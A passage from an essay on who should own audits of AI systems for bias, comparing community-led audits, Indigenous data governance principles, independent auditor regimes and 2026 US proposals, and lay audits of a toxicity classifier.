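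This seems the best of the three arguments because it doesn't assume that the company is acting in bad faith. Anyone who audits for a whole user base has a reason to give priority to the problems that affect the most people. But community ownership doesn't create more data, so rates for a small group will remain uncertain whoever calculates them, as they were for the 285 non-binary entries in the Barcelona audit. Small numbers are less of a problem for a bounty than for a statistical audit, because a few well-documented cases can be enough to show that a harm exists.

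### How much the workshop supports

Dennler and colleagues go further and say that bounties "cannot" be effective unless companies and marginalised communities have less unequal power, by which they mean that communities own the bounties. Taken literally, this is too strong, because Twitter owned its contest and the entrants still found problems that the company's published analysis had missed. If an effective bounty is one that gives the community control over what happens next, the claim is true almost by definition. Even then, owning the bounty wouldn't be enough, since the company could ignore the results. Dennler and colleagues partly accept this, as they call bounties "incomplete" and also want communities to take part in design and have a means of redress.

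The evidence for the claim is also thin. Nobody at the workshop tested a community-owned bounty, so there is no result to compare with Twitter's. The participants were all attending an academic conference. They spoke English, mostly belonged to institutions and knew enough about AI to criticise it. Dennler and colleagues acknowledge that people without those advantages might have said other things. The organisers didn't record how many participants were queer. They also facilitated the discussions, analysed the notes and wrote the paper.

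Dennler and colleagues write that "many participants" questioned who owned the audits, but they counted the theme of ownership, incentives and responsibilities in two of nine teams. Both were online teams, whose task was to criticise an existing framework. A broader theme, about who controls bounties and the systems they test, came up in five teams, one of which asked who gets to decide what counts as fair. The workshop is therefore more useful as a source of arguments than as a measure of opinion. It shows that some well-informed people, given time to think about bounties, object to company control, but not how many queer people share the objection or whether a different owner would find more bias.

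One of the two teams that raised ownership doubted its own solution and asked, "Will the same power structures be replicated?" A community bounty would still need organisers and judges. Three teams complained that bounties favour people with technical skills, and those people are the most likely to run one.

### The power to refuse

The same team also said that the right response to a harmful system is often "you should not be doing this" rather than an improvement. A bounty can't produce that answer, because its rubric scores faults in a system's output, and a fault implies a repair, such as better training data. The rubric would have nothing to score in an entry arguing that the system should not exist.

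Some participants wanted communities, in coalition with researchers, to be able to veto an AI system entirely, which would be a much larger power than owning an audit. *Data Refusal from Below*, a framework summarised in *A systematic review of responsible stewardship of research and health data*, describes refusals by whether they are individual or collective, whether they come before or after the event, whether they close off possibilities or create them, and who bears the burden. A veto is collective and could be used before anyone builds the system, whereas a person who declines to enter a bounty they dislike is refusing individually and usually late.

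A veto can also harm the people who use it. One team asked whether employers should use algorithms in hiring, and noted that answering no means assuming nothing could improve on current practice. Human recruiters discriminate too, and refusing the software leaves their decisions in place.

*A Mulching Proposal* (Keyes, Hutson and Durbin, 2019) uses satire to show what can happen when the people affected by a system cannot refuse it. An imaginary company uses an algorithm to pick out elderly people with few friends, whom drones collect and a factory turns into food. An audit finds that the algorithm selects 44.6% of white cisgender men but no more than 3.4% of transgender or non-binary people in any racial group. The engineers add data on 3,000 more people, and the algorithm then selects between 41% and 57% of every group. The rate for white cisgender men is still 44.6%, so the company has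 made the system fairer by killing more people in the other groups. Focus groups had reacted badly to the whole idea, but they had no means of stopping it, and the company treated their reaction as anxiety for the researchers to relieve.

Few real systems have an obviously wicked purpose, and a bad objective is harder to notice when it sounds reasonable. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) gives the example of software that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The software predicted how much each patient would cost, as a stand-in for how much care the patient needed. Because less money had been spent on Black patients than on white patients with comparable illnesses, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Replacing cost with a closer measure of need would have raised the proportion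 of Black patients selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The software predicted cost competently, so an audit that only checked the accuracy of those predictions could have passed it. Ragnedda and Ruiu argue that an audit which begins after an institution has chosen the objective may certify an unequal policy. They call this "bias laundering": a political choice becomes a technical target, passes a set of compliance tests and returns to the public with an audit's authority. Nobody has to conceal anything for this to happen. To prevent it, they propose that audits include a "power test" with four questions:

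- Who defined the problem? The audit should name whoever chose the objective, the alternatives they considered, and any stand-in measure such as cost.
- Who controls the system? This covers the data, the model and the contracts, including whether a public body could drop the supplier without losing essential services.
- Who receives the benefits and who bears the errors? A system may save an agency money by leaving applicants with more delays and appeals.
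- Who can contest the decision? Affected people need a way to correct their data, reach a responsible person and obtain a remedy in time.

Ragnedda and Ruiu also want affected communities to have standing, though not a veto, to influence a system's objectives before anyone deploys it. They would add this to existing impact assessments and purchasing reviews without creating a new agency. Their proposal goes further than current European law, since the EU's AI Act only encourages affected groups to take part in rights assessments "where appropriate".

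The health example supports community ownership less than it first appears to. Researchers discovered that the software had the wrong objective by comparing patients' scores with their health after it was in use. Patients could hardly have seen the pattern themselves, since it appears only when someone compares many people's records. So an auditor can question an objective if the audit's scope is wide enough and the auditor has the data. A community with standing at the design stage could have asked why the software predicted cost, but it might not have known how misleading cost would be.

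### Indigenous data governance

A community that wants to refuse needs some authority to do so. First Nations in Canada have claimed that authority over research since long before anyone proposed a bias bounty. In 1998 a committee steering a national health survey drew up principles now known as OCAP, which the First Nations Information Governance Centre's *The First Nations Principles of OCAP®* defines as follows:

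- **Ownership:** a community owns information about itself collectively, just as a person owns personal information.
- **Control:** First Nations are within their rights to seek control over every stage of research and information management that affects them, including the planning and the review.
- **Access:** First Nations must be able to obtain information about themselves wherever it is, and to decide who else may have it.
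- **Possession:** the community physically holds the data, which lets it assert and protect its ownership.

The committee began with only ownership, control and access. It added possession after a legal review by Krista Yao, according to a First Nations Centre paper, *Ownership, Control, Access, and Possession (OCAP) or Self-Determination Applied to Research* (2004). Yao had pointed out that people could use access-to-information requests to obtain statistics the government held, regardless of any agreement about ownership. The same problem would arise in a bias bounty. A company might promise that the community owns the reports, but that would offer little protection if the reports were stored on the company's servers.

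The paper lists the grievances behind OCAP. Researchers arrived with study designs that were finished and often funded, and asked communities to approve them. They published interpretations that no First Nations representative had reviewed, and often failed to bring the results back. An invitation to join a company's bounty can look rather similar, because the company has already chosen the system, written the rubric and set the prizes.

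First Nations organisations use these powers in several ways. Some refuse to join projects that don't respect OCAP. Others require a review before publication, or agree to a "right to dissent", which lets the community and the researchers each publish their own interpretation. For the health survey, nobody could release a community's statistics without permission from its authorities, and a committee appointed by chiefs decided whether to release national figures. The right to dissent would suit bias audits because it would prevent a company from suppressing a finding and a community from publishing the only interpretation of it. The paper reports that partners rarely need to use this right because it gives them a reason to settle their differences first.

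Critics of OCAP say that communities lack the expertise for serious research. The paper argues that this is a poor reason to take control away from them, because communities build expertise by running projects. It gives the example of a health board in northern Quebec that restricted its research funding to local and regional organisations in the early 1990s. The resulting community-led projects were "uneven" in scientific rigour but clearly superior in relevance and effect, though this last judgement is the writer's opinion as a participant and was not based on measurement.

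A story in the same paper shows both the appeal and the danger of community control. An Aboriginal community of about 1,000 people wanted to know which children were sniffing solvents and how to help them. An outside researcher designed confidential interviews that would take about two years and give a rough estimate of how many children were sniffing, without naming them. Instead, a few respected adults went from classroom to classroom and asked "Who sniffs?", and the children pointed. This took an afternoon, and families soon received offers of counselling and treatment.

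The community got a usable answer, but the method exposed children in front of their classmates. By the paper's own account, an academic ethics board would probably have rejected it. For people who fear being outed, such exposure could itself be the harm under investigation. A community that owns an audit can still mistreat its own members, so it must still get each member's consent, whatever rights it acquires as a group.

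Indigenous researchers from several countries drafted a broader set of principles, called CARE, in Botswana in November 2018. CARE stands for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. It is meant to complement the open-data movement's earlier FAIR principles, which hold that data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance's *CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance* argues that the FAIR principles promote sharing while ignoring differences in power.

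Two CARE provisions, set out in full in *Indigenous Data Sovereignty and Governance* (Carroll, Cummins and Martinez, 2022), bear directly on bias audits. The first gives Indigenous peoples collective and individual rights to free, prior and informed consent. Under the second, anyone assessing benefits and harms should do so from the perspective of the people to whom the data relate. In an audit, this would let the affected community set the criteria. CARE also defines Indigenous data broadly enough to include commercial and corporate data about individuals, so the definition would cover much of the data an AI company holds about its Indigenous users.

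It is easier to claim authority over data than to exercise it. In a diagram, Carroll and colleagues arrange data on a scale of control, with tribal enrolment records at the high end and social media at the low end. Most bias audits examine systems near the low end, where a company collected the data and runs the software.

OCAP and CARE are useful models for dividing the powers in an audit, but most other communities can't claim the authority behind them. First Nations have governments, treaty rights and a constitutional status in Canada, and assert jurisdiction over research in their communities. The 2004 paper contrasts them with groups that merely share an interest or condition, such as men with prostate cancer. Queer users of a chatbot are closer to the second case, because no council can grant or refuse consent for all of them. The First Nations Information Governance Centre also insists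 that OCAP is specifically for First Nations. It trademarked the name after finding that researchers and others were misrepresenting the principles, so an auditor can't simply attach the label to a community project elsewhere.

### Audits that began with communities

Communities without governments of their own can draw on another tradition, participatory action research, in which the people affected by a problem are fellow researchers and the work is meant to bring about change. One line of it goes back to the psychologist Kurt Lewin, who described a repeating cycle of planning, action and fact-finding in 1946. *Community-academic partnerships in HIV-related research* quotes his view that "research that produces nothing but books will not suffice". Another line began with social justice movements in Latin America in the 1970s, according to *Mapping key issues and useful theory*. That paper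 also describes Sherry Arnstein's "ladder of participation", which runs from token informing and consulting up to control by the participants. The user audits that company practitioners described to Deng and colleagues would rank well below the top.

Community groups once ran their own studies of discrimination. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, 2021) traces these studies to the United States in the 1940s and 1950s, when civic groups had few civil rights laws to rely on and needed evidence to persuade people. In a "community self-survey", residents organised the study and conducted the interviews, while researchers gave training and support. A 1951 manual said that "knowledge self-obtained seems more authentic than second-hand knowledge". Some groups then met the organisations they had tested to discuss the results. In the 1970s, the federal housing department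 paid for large studies of housing discrimination. Community groups helped carry them out, and the studies influenced national policy.

Community control of audits later faded, though no one had shown that it didn't work. Partnerships took a lot of time and money, and universities gave researchers little credit for them. Academic standards also shifted towards tighter experimental control. Researchers increasingly sent out fictitious job applications that differed only in a detail such as the applicant's name, which let a few people test thousands of employers without community testers.

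These studies are more precise but can be less useful to the people they concern. In many of them each employer receives only one application, so researchers can estimate discrimination across a labour market but can't say which employers discriminate. Vecchione and colleagues quote a description of this result as "villainy without villains". A community that wants to confront a landlord needs to know which landlord discriminates. Bias audits of AI usually start from a named system, so they can avoid this problem and serve the older purpose again.

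Community audits do lose precision, because volunteers have less training and tend to report what struck them, not a representative sample. Vecchione and colleagues suggest that researchers use community reports to decide where to look, then run systematic tests to establish how common the problem is. This would keep the community's influence over the audit's scope while addressing the doubts of people who don't trust its evidence.

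### Eticas's method

Eticas, an auditing organisation based on a similar combination, has turned the idea into a procedure. *Community-led AI Audits*, by Galdon-Clavell, Wu and Byrum, cites this history and describes nine steps, the first six for planning and the last three for execution. Auditors and communities can reorder the steps to suit the case. Galdon-Clavell founded Eticas and also carried out the Barcelona hiring audit.

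| Step | What happens | The community's part |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Choose a system | The partners pick a system with social impact and check for possible ways in | Reports harms and may propose the audit |
| 2. Analyse the context | The auditor reviews the technology and policy, and holds interviews | Explains how the system affects daily life |
| 3. Map the stakeholders | The partners list developers, operators and affected groups | Helps to show who has power over whom |
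| 4. Assess feasibility | The auditor checks what data the law allows them to obtain | Contributes practical knowledge of the system |
| 5. Build alliances | The auditor designs the research with communities and civil society groups | Brings contacts and trust |
| 6. Design the method | The partners settle the questions, scope, methods and timetable | The auditor consults it |
| 7. Collect data | The partners gather outputs, records and testimony | Leads, collaborates, supplies data or observes, depending on the method |
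| 8. Analyse data | The partners interpret the results | May lead on lived experience; the auditor explains the technical parts |
| 9. Recommend changes | The partners write reports and proposals | Uses them to demand changes |

Step 3 is important because users of a system aren't always the people it harms. Recruiters use CV-screening software, for example, but its errors harm applicants. An audit that invited only users to take part would leave those applicants out.

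The choice of method in step 6 largely determines how much the community does later. In an "experimental user" test, members help to design the experiments and then carry them out on the real system. In crowdsourcing, they donate records of their ordinary use, which Europeans can often obtain by asking a company for their personal data. Ethnography relies on interviews and observation. When an audit compares a system's predictions with what happened, a community group may have kept better records than the state. Members have less to do when auditors create fake accounts or collect a platform's results automatically, and they only advise and observe when auditors review the source code. The methods that reveal the most about a system's workings therefore leave the least for the community to do, unless its members include programmers.

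Before collecting personal data, the auditor must obtain written consent on a form that states what the data are for and where and how long the auditor will store them. The auditor then removes names and other identifying details, and replaces exact figures with ranges or averages. If the partners publish the audit, they release only summaries or synthetic data, and other researchers have to apply for the originals. These rules address the privacy risks that the queer workshop raised, but they don't meet OCAP's standard of possession because they don't require the community to hold the data.

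Three of Eticas's audits show what community partners can contribute. For a study of RisCanvi, which estimates whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend, the prisoners' rights group Iridia identified interviewees and helped interview them. Cedown Jerez, which supports people with Down syndrome, recruited volunteers to test Azul, Zurich Insurance Group's system for pricing life insurance from a scan of the customer's face. For an audit of ride-hailing services, Fundación Secretariado Gitano supplied the locations of Roma settlements that official records often miss. Eticas could hardly have bought this help from a technical consultancy, because it depended on the groups' years of contact with the people concerned.

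In each case, however, an established organisation acted on the community's behalf, and Eticas remained the auditor. Several steps in the method also require only consultation with the community. The method is best described as shared ownership, and the community's share varies between audits. A community that wanted full ownership would need a written agreement giving it the final say on scope, data and publication, much like those First Nations negotiate with researchers.

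Galdon-Clavell and colleagues recommend planning the audit around the action that will follow it. The Eticas Foundation's *Community-led AI Audits*, a short public guide to the method, gives lawsuits, policy proposals and advocacy campaigns as examples. This makes it more likely that someone will use the findings. It also gives the partners a reason to look hardest for whatever would help the campaign, a conflict of interest comparable to the one in company audits. Eticas's main safeguard is to make its work reproducible, and it has been putting the materials from past audits online so that others can check the analysis.

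## The case for independent auditors that the company does not choose

A company that tests its own product has a stake in the result, and so does a community that plans to use the result in a lawsuit or a campaign. A third position holds that neither should own the audit, and that a qualified outsider should carry it out, with a legal right to see inside the system and no need to please either side. The usual model is financial auditing, where investors can rely on a company's accounts because an outsider has checked them under rules that the company didn't write.

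Under this arrangement, control of the audit is split among the law, a regulator and the auditor, so nobody owns all of it. Supporters expect this division to produce more accurate findings, and most of their evidence comes from industries other than AI.

### Evidence from other industries

In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji and colleagues compare audit regimes across industries and warn that an outside audit can be independent in name only. When the company picks and pays the auditor, sets the scope and controls access, and no one has to act on the findings, the audit may work no differently from an internal one.

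The best evidence offered for independent auditors concerns who chooses and pays the auditor. Drivers are less likely to return to an emissions-testing station that has failed their car, so lenient stations keep more customers. Stations that can sell drivers more services besides testing are also more likely to pass cars that exceed the emissions limits. In a randomised trial in India, pollution auditors reported more accurately when a common fund paid them instead of the companies they audited. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen was earning both audit and consulting fees from Enron while the energy company overstated its profits by $1.5 billion. Congress responded in 2002 by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which supervises the auditors of public companies.

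Raji and colleagues want a similar board for AI audits, either inside a public agency or as a separate institution. A regulator or accrediting body would choose each auditor, or a central fund would pay the auditors. The board would set audit standards and discipline auditors who broke them. It could also ban auditors from selling other services to the companies they audit.

A harder question is whether the board should make auditors rotate between companies. In a study of nearly 17,000 supplier audits, auditors were more lenient with firms they had inspected before. But an auditor who stays learns how the company works, and a newcomer could take a long time to understand, say, the data behind a large platform's housing advertisements. The evidence on compulsory rotation is mixed, so Raji and colleagues leave the choice to the board.

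Auditors also need to see what the company would prefer to hide. Patients at 205 English hospitals found the wards cleaner during inspection periods, which suggests that hospitals prepare for inspectors. Raji and colleagues found that every audit system they examined gives auditors some access to confidential material, and they consider the lack of such access the greatest weakness of AI auditing. They suggest "mediated" access as a compromise between auditors' needs and trade secrecy. For example, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face-recognition software through a special interface, so companies can have their models tested without exposing them.

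Auditors need qualifications. Food-safety inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time about how to apply the health code, and a randomised trial found that training and peer review made them more accurate and consistent. Raji and colleagues therefore recommend training, common standards and accreditation, in which a professional body approves auditors and can later withdraw that approval. They prefer this to a state licence because licensing tends to reduce the number of people who can do the work, and studies of accountants, dentists and teachers don't consistently show that it improves quality. Their evidence is stronger for training and standards than for accreditation, where it mostly shows that the practice is widespread, not that it works. Very detailed standards can also encourage auditors to tick boxes.

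After the audit, the auditor would file a report in a public register, which would release a summary to everyone or to approved readers. This would prevent a company from hiding a bad result behind a non-disclosure agreement. The register could also adopt an incentive used by the PCAOB, which doesn't publish the defects it finds in an audit firm's work if the firm fixes them within 12 months. A similar grace period would ease companies' fear that honest results will end up in court. But people rejected by a biased system might not learn of the bias for a year, or ever, so the grace period suits a product's minor faults better than a serious disparity in hiring.

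Finally, somebody has to decide which systems to audit and what to ask about them. Raji and colleagues propose a national system for reporting harm from algorithms, partly because complaints about nursing homes have predicted how the homes perform at later inspections. But people in low-income and minority neighbourhoods are less likely to report problems with their streets, and might also be less likely to report a biased algorithm. Raji and colleagues also advise auditors to replace "Is there bias?" with a precise question, such as whether an advertising platform violates a particular provision of the Fair Housing Act. Such a question is easier to answer and enforce, but it misses harms that the law doesn't cover, which may include a chatbot demeaning a group of people.

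These comparisons support independent selection and payment of auditors more than any particular way of measuring bias. An emissions station tests a car against an agreed limit, whereas a bias auditor often has to choose the measure and the threshold. Raji and colleagues also note that their survey of other industries is selective and looks at each feature separately. The features may depend on one another, so wider access might achieve little if the auditor isn't independent. Raji and colleagues want to stop relying on internal audits alone, not to abolish them.

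### What auditors want

Auditors themselves support many of these reforms. For *Who Audits the Auditors?*, Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini identified 438 people and 189 organisations involved in AI auditing or closely related work. They interviewed leading figures in the field and ran a survey that received 152 responses, 56 from people who had worked on an audit and the rest from researchers, advocates, regulators and others.

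Only 7% of the auditors surveyed used a standard framework and set of tools. No first-party auditor reported lacking the necessary data or technical access, but 58% of second-party and 50% of third-party auditors did. Both of these groups were small, with only 16 second-party and 11 third-party auditors in the survey. Most auditors (80%) had recommended changes that were never made, and 65% couldn't get the company to commit to fixing problems by a set date.

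The auditors also disclosed little. Of 43 asked for a link to their methods, only seven provided any documentation and four linked to results. Several said confidentiality agreements prevented them from sharing this information. O'Neil said she couldn't demand publication because clients would hire someone else. This is a good argument for making disclosure compulsory. If the law required every auditor to publish, a company couldn't avoid disclosure by hiring a different one.

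Costanza-Chock and colleagues make six recommendations, which had very different levels of support:

| Recommendation | Support in the survey |
|---|---|
| Require independent audits against clear standards | 95% wanted a legal requirement: 53% for high-stakes systems only, 42% for all systems |
| Tell people when an algorithm makes decisions about them | Second-highest of 13 priorities for regulation |
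| Require disclosure of key findings | 82% in favour: 42% wanted full results, 39% only key figures |
| Consider real-world harm, with a standard way to report incidents | Incident reporting was the third-highest priority |
| Involve the people most likely to be harmed | 41% of auditors called this critical to their work |
| Evaluate auditors and consider accrediting them | Accreditation was among the three lowest priorities, and 75 respondents ranked it last |

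The low support for accreditation is awkward for a position that depends on qualified outsiders. Costanza-Chock and colleagues worry that accreditation could become a rubber stamp, or exclude journalists and community groups who have exposed harmful systems. They also heard from auditors who feared that careless competitors would sell superficial audits. They therefore recommend that the field formally evaluate auditors but only consider accrediting them. Three years later, *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025) still described AI assurance as an "emerging field".

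### Safeguards for independence

The most detailed recent plan concerns the companies that build the most capable AI systems. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want private auditors, both commercial and non-profit, to check these companies' claims about safety and security using information that the public can't see. They propose several protections against undue influence:

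- Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships.
- Standard terms of engagement would stop a company from shopping for a favourable auditor, for instance one willing to accept a narrow scope.
- People moving between an AI company and an auditing job, in either direction, would have to wait out a cooling-off period.
- Auditors could define their own measures and criteria. The company could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions.

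A non-profit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB would oversee the auditors. It could revoke their accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. Brundage and colleagues also want each audit rated from 1 to 4 for how much confidence it justifies. The best current practice reaches level 1. At level 2, auditors would see more non-public information and rely less on the company's statements. Levels 3 and 4 aren't yet feasible. An audit's conclusions would lapse once the conditions behind them changed. This would also help with bias audits, because an update to a hiring model can make last month's impact ratio irrelevant.

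Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit, but they don't settle on one. According to Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*, this dependence is already a practical problem because many assessors are small organisations that can easily come to rely on the developers they evaluate. Until the payment model changes, even a carefully regulated auditor could still be a second-party auditor.

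The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse, funded by company fees, that would accredit auditors and assign them to audits. The company would then have no say over who audited it, and the auditor would have no client to please. This comes closer to the third position than anything in *Frontier AI Auditing*. The proposal's weakness is that the fees are "opt-in", so a company expecting a bad result could presumably stay out unless customers or regulators gave it a strong reason to join.

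Having someone other than the company choose the auditor is also not enough if the evidence is unreliable. Ghanem and Al-Bander grade an audit's independence on control, shared components and evidence, and use the lowest of the three grades for the whole audit. If an auditor scores 3 for control but relies on logs that the company could have changed unnoticed, the audit scores 1 for evidence and therefore 1 overall.

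The grade for shared components matters when auditors use AI to do some of the checking. An AI auditor built on the same model as the system it tests may overlook the same faults. Ghanem and Al-Bander borrow a formula from survey statistics to show how little extra auditors then add. If *n* auditors tend to miss the same faults, with a correlation of *ρ* between their misses, they are worth only

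*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent auditors. At a correlation of 0.5, ten auditors are worth about 1.8, and no number of them can be worth more than two. Their paper isn't about bias, but the same reasoning would apply if an auditor used one chatbot to look for stereotypes in the output of a closely related one.

A badly designed audit that gets a high grade is only "well-attested irrelevance", as Ghanem and Al-Bander put it. They would at least require auditors to declare the scope of important evidence: whether the observation was complete, which population it came from, and what the auditor left out and why. A declaration for the pymetrics study would have to mention the applicants whose race data was missing.

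### The American proposals of 2026

Johnson reported in October that California and dozens of countries want compulsory AI audits, although lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls (*‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, 2026). The plans differ widely on who would own the audits. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), by the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American civil liberties organisation, describes proposals for audits of particular uses, a market of private organisations that certify models, a single testing body, government approval before release, and outside assessors placed inside AI companies.

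The new measures mostly concern safety. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* (2026) summarises laws in Illinois, California and Virginia. The advocacy group had advised or testified on some of them. A fourth initiative, an accord between the White House and large AI companies, was released on 29 September.

| Measure | What it does | Does it require a bias audit? |
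|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Makes developers of frontier models undergo an independent audit every year | No: the law is about catastrophic risk, cybersecurity and internal governance |
| California SB 813 | Starts a process to set standards for organisations that verify AI systems | No: it sets up the standards, not a duty to test for bias |
| California AB 1405 | Creates a state register of AI auditors, with rules on their conduct | No: it regulates auditors but doesn't order an audit |
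| Virginia HB 797 | Orders a study of how to license AI auditors | No |
| White House accord | Calls on developers to have outsiders assess their safeguards | Not as reported: the commitments concern safety safeguards |

The California register could affect bias audits. A 2025 California Assembly analysis of an earlier version of AB 1405 defined a "covered audit" as one that any state law requires an independent auditor to perform. If California later required bias audits of hiring software, the register's rules could apply to them. According to CalMatters, the bill forbids auditors to negotiate a job with the audited company during an audit, or to accept an audit if a financial or other relationship would impair their objectivity. The state can investigate violations and remove an auditor from the register. But these rules govern auditors' conduct and leave the choice of auditor to the company.

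Other proposals also leave bias aside. A California Assembly analysis of a 2026 bill to create an AI standards commission refers to "safety, efficacy, reliability, and security". The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft, puts independent verification under the heading of frontier AI governance. The four kinds of risk in *Frontier AI Auditing* are misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and social effects such as addiction. An auditor could treat discrimination as unintended behaviour, but the list doesn't name it. A developer might therefore pass a rigorous yearly audit without anyone checking how its model treats different groups. Most sellers of hiring or tenant-screening software don't build frontier models, so the Illinois law wouldn't apply to them.

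The accord is also vague about independence. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that it doesn't define who may carry out an assessment or how to handle conflicts of interest. An assessor could help design a company's controls and then approve them. Desai heads Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assurance, and would benefit from rules that favour accredited firms. The criticism is still reasonable, because two companies could meet the same commitment with very different audits. Desai suggests disclosure of conflicts, minimum qualifications and review of the auditors' work, which would leave companies free to hire firms such as Schellman.

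The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a badly designed auditing system could neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. It cites New York City's law on hiring audits, whose scope was apparently too narrow to change much. The center's companion piece, *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026*, accepts that outside assessors could reduce conflicts of interest and bring in more perspectives. But it points out that nobody has a dependable way to build tests that measure what assessors intend, and that experts disagree about which risks matter most, so an independent auditor can still choose the wrong test.

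### Professional blind spots

Supporters of community ownership object that professional auditors bring their own assumptions and clients. NIST is an example of the first problem. Although it is a public body independent of the companies, with no face-recognition product to sell, for years it regularly tested such software without measuring differences between demographic groups. It began measuring them after the Algorithmic Justice League's Gender Shades audit, and in 2019 it reported that Asian and African American people were up to 100 times more likely than white men to be misidentified.

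Clients can narrow the questions further. In the survey for *Who Audits the Auditors?*, age, race and sex were the only protected characteristics that more than half of auditors said they considered. Alex Vaughan, then chief science officer of pymetrics, said its clients had no legal duty to check for unequal effects on very small groups, and that small samples also made this difficult. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) describes the wider field as driven largely by traditional auditors, standard-setting, share prices and venture capital. A clearinghouse that assigned auditors would free them from dependence on any single client, but they might still share the outlook of the industry, since many of them trained in it and hope to work there.

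Auditors rarely show that they consult the people at risk. In the same survey, 19 of 46 auditors said that involving those people was critical, but only two linked to a method that showed any evidence of doing so. These figures probably overstate the neglect, because so few auditors could share any documents. The survey also focused on professionals and didn't systematically include community-based auditors. But the interviews give some reason to believe the complaint. An audit lead at a social media company had seen many workshops with users lead to minor product changes, but none lead to changes in the model, code or data.

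One reply is that accreditation can require auditors to involve affected groups. Auditors could lose their credentials unless they show whom they consulted before setting the scope, what those people asked them to test, and why they rejected any of the requests. This rule would be easy to add to a system that already inspects auditors' work, and it might have led NIST to compare demographic groups earlier. But auditors can treat consultation as a formality, and they would still decide what to do with the answers. The requirement would be stronger if affected groups could appeal to the oversight board when an auditor refused to test a harm they had reported.

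Another reply is to accredit community organisations. Raji and colleagues want certification to be open to public interest groups, journalists and law firms, because academic researchers may choose new questions over ones that matter to the people affected. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) also argues that Europe's system of AI audits needs researchers and civil society groups. Accreditation would give such groups access and credibility they now lack. But it would also take money and time, and hold them to professional standards that might discourage the open advocacy their communities value them for.

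A register can also exclude people. The Transparency Coalition says that California's AB 1405 forbids anyone who isn't registered to offer or conduct an AI audit. The 2025 Assembly analysis defined an AI auditor more narrowly, as someone who assesses a system on behalf of a third party. Under that definition, a queer youth group testing a chatbot for its own purposes wouldn't have to register. Under a broader rule it might, and a law meant to keep companies from choosing weak auditors could stop communities from doing their own audits.

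## What communities, crowds and experts each find

The argument for community ownership assumes that people who live with a system notice problems that specialists never think to test for. If professionals found the same problems anyway, stopping communities from running their own audits would do little harm. Several studies since 2022, most of them small, have examined parts of this assumption and partly support it. People without technical training raise problems that earlier experts had missed, but they also overlook some and disagree a good deal about which ones deserve attention.

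Most of these studies didn't recruit an affected community. Some recruited users of a system, who may or may not suffer from its errors. Others hired crowd workers, who complete short paid tasks online. A crowd worker who reads a description of a housing algorithm isn't in the same position as a tenant the algorithm rejected, so results from crowds may not match what an affected community would find.

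### Adding to what experts had found

The closest comparison with experts comes from audits of Perspective API, which scores how toxic an online comment is. Publishers including The New York Times have used it to send comments to a moderator or reject them. Technical experts had already audited the software when Lam, Gordon and colleagues (2022) asked 17 people without technical training to audit it too. Their paper, *End-User Audits*, argues that experts can test only the hypotheses that occur to them, while users see a system working in situations that auditors never encounter.

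The participants used a web tool called IndieLabel. Stanford HAI's *A DIY Approach to Algorithmic Audits* (2022) explains how it works:

1. The auditor rates about 20 comments on a five-point scale, from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic".
2. Software predicts how the same person would rate a much larger set of comments. Like a film recommendation service, it relies on ratings that other people have already given. This takes about 30 seconds.
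3. The auditor picks a topic, or defines one with a list of words, and sees where Perspective's scores differ from the predicted ratings.
4. The auditor selects examples and writes a report that explains what is wrong with them.

A user who disagrees with a system can usually only complain about one decision. IndieLabel takes the user's judgement as the standard and searches the whole dataset for departures from it, so a single complaint can lead to evidence of a pattern. An audit of several topics takes about half an hour.

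Working separately, the participants raised the same kinds of problems that experts had found, and some new ones. Perspective too often flagged comments about sensitive subjects such as race and sexual assault, and it missed some veiled forms of hate. It also flagged slurs that the targeted groups have reclaimed. An expert testing the software with a list of slurs might count those flags as successes, but a member of one of those groups would know that friends use the word with each other.

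This is good evidence that lay auditors can add new findings, but it doesn't show that they do better than experts. The experts worked earlier, with different tools and aims, and might have found the same things if asked to look again. Lam and colleagues also evaluated a tool they had built. The tool needs a dataset of many different people's ratings of the same comments, which a company could decline to provide.

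The software also isn't always wrong when a person disagrees with it. Participants disagreed about a slur for people with intellectual disabilities. Some objected only when a commenter used it as an insult, while others objected to any use. Michelle Lam, who led the study, wanted developers to see such disagreements and then decide openly how their system should handle them. That would make the audit participatory, but the company would still control the rubric.

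Disagreements of this kind partly follow group lines. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, surveyed 17,280 people about comments from Reddit, Twitter and 4chan. LGBTQ+ people, young adults and people who had experienced harassment were more likely than others to call a randomly chosen comment toxic. Software that learns from the average rating will therefore tend to leave up comments that these groups would want removed. The survey doesn't show whose threshold is right, but its size makes it a solid reason to care who does the judging. Several of the researchers worked at Google, whose sister unit Jigsaw developed the toxicity classifier Perspective, so a company can learn about such differences without giving up any control.

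Later projects have moved on to software that generates images. *All Eyes on the Ranker* (Rezk, Di Campli San Vito and colleagues, 2026) describes one of them, WeAudit, as a platform that helps individual users document harms they perceive and report them to the people who build these systems. Its designers worked with both users and industry practitioners, because engineers may not know what to change after reading a report that makes sense to a user. WeAudit addresses this weakness of lay audits, but practitioners still decide what to do with the reports.

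### How a short lesson redirected the search

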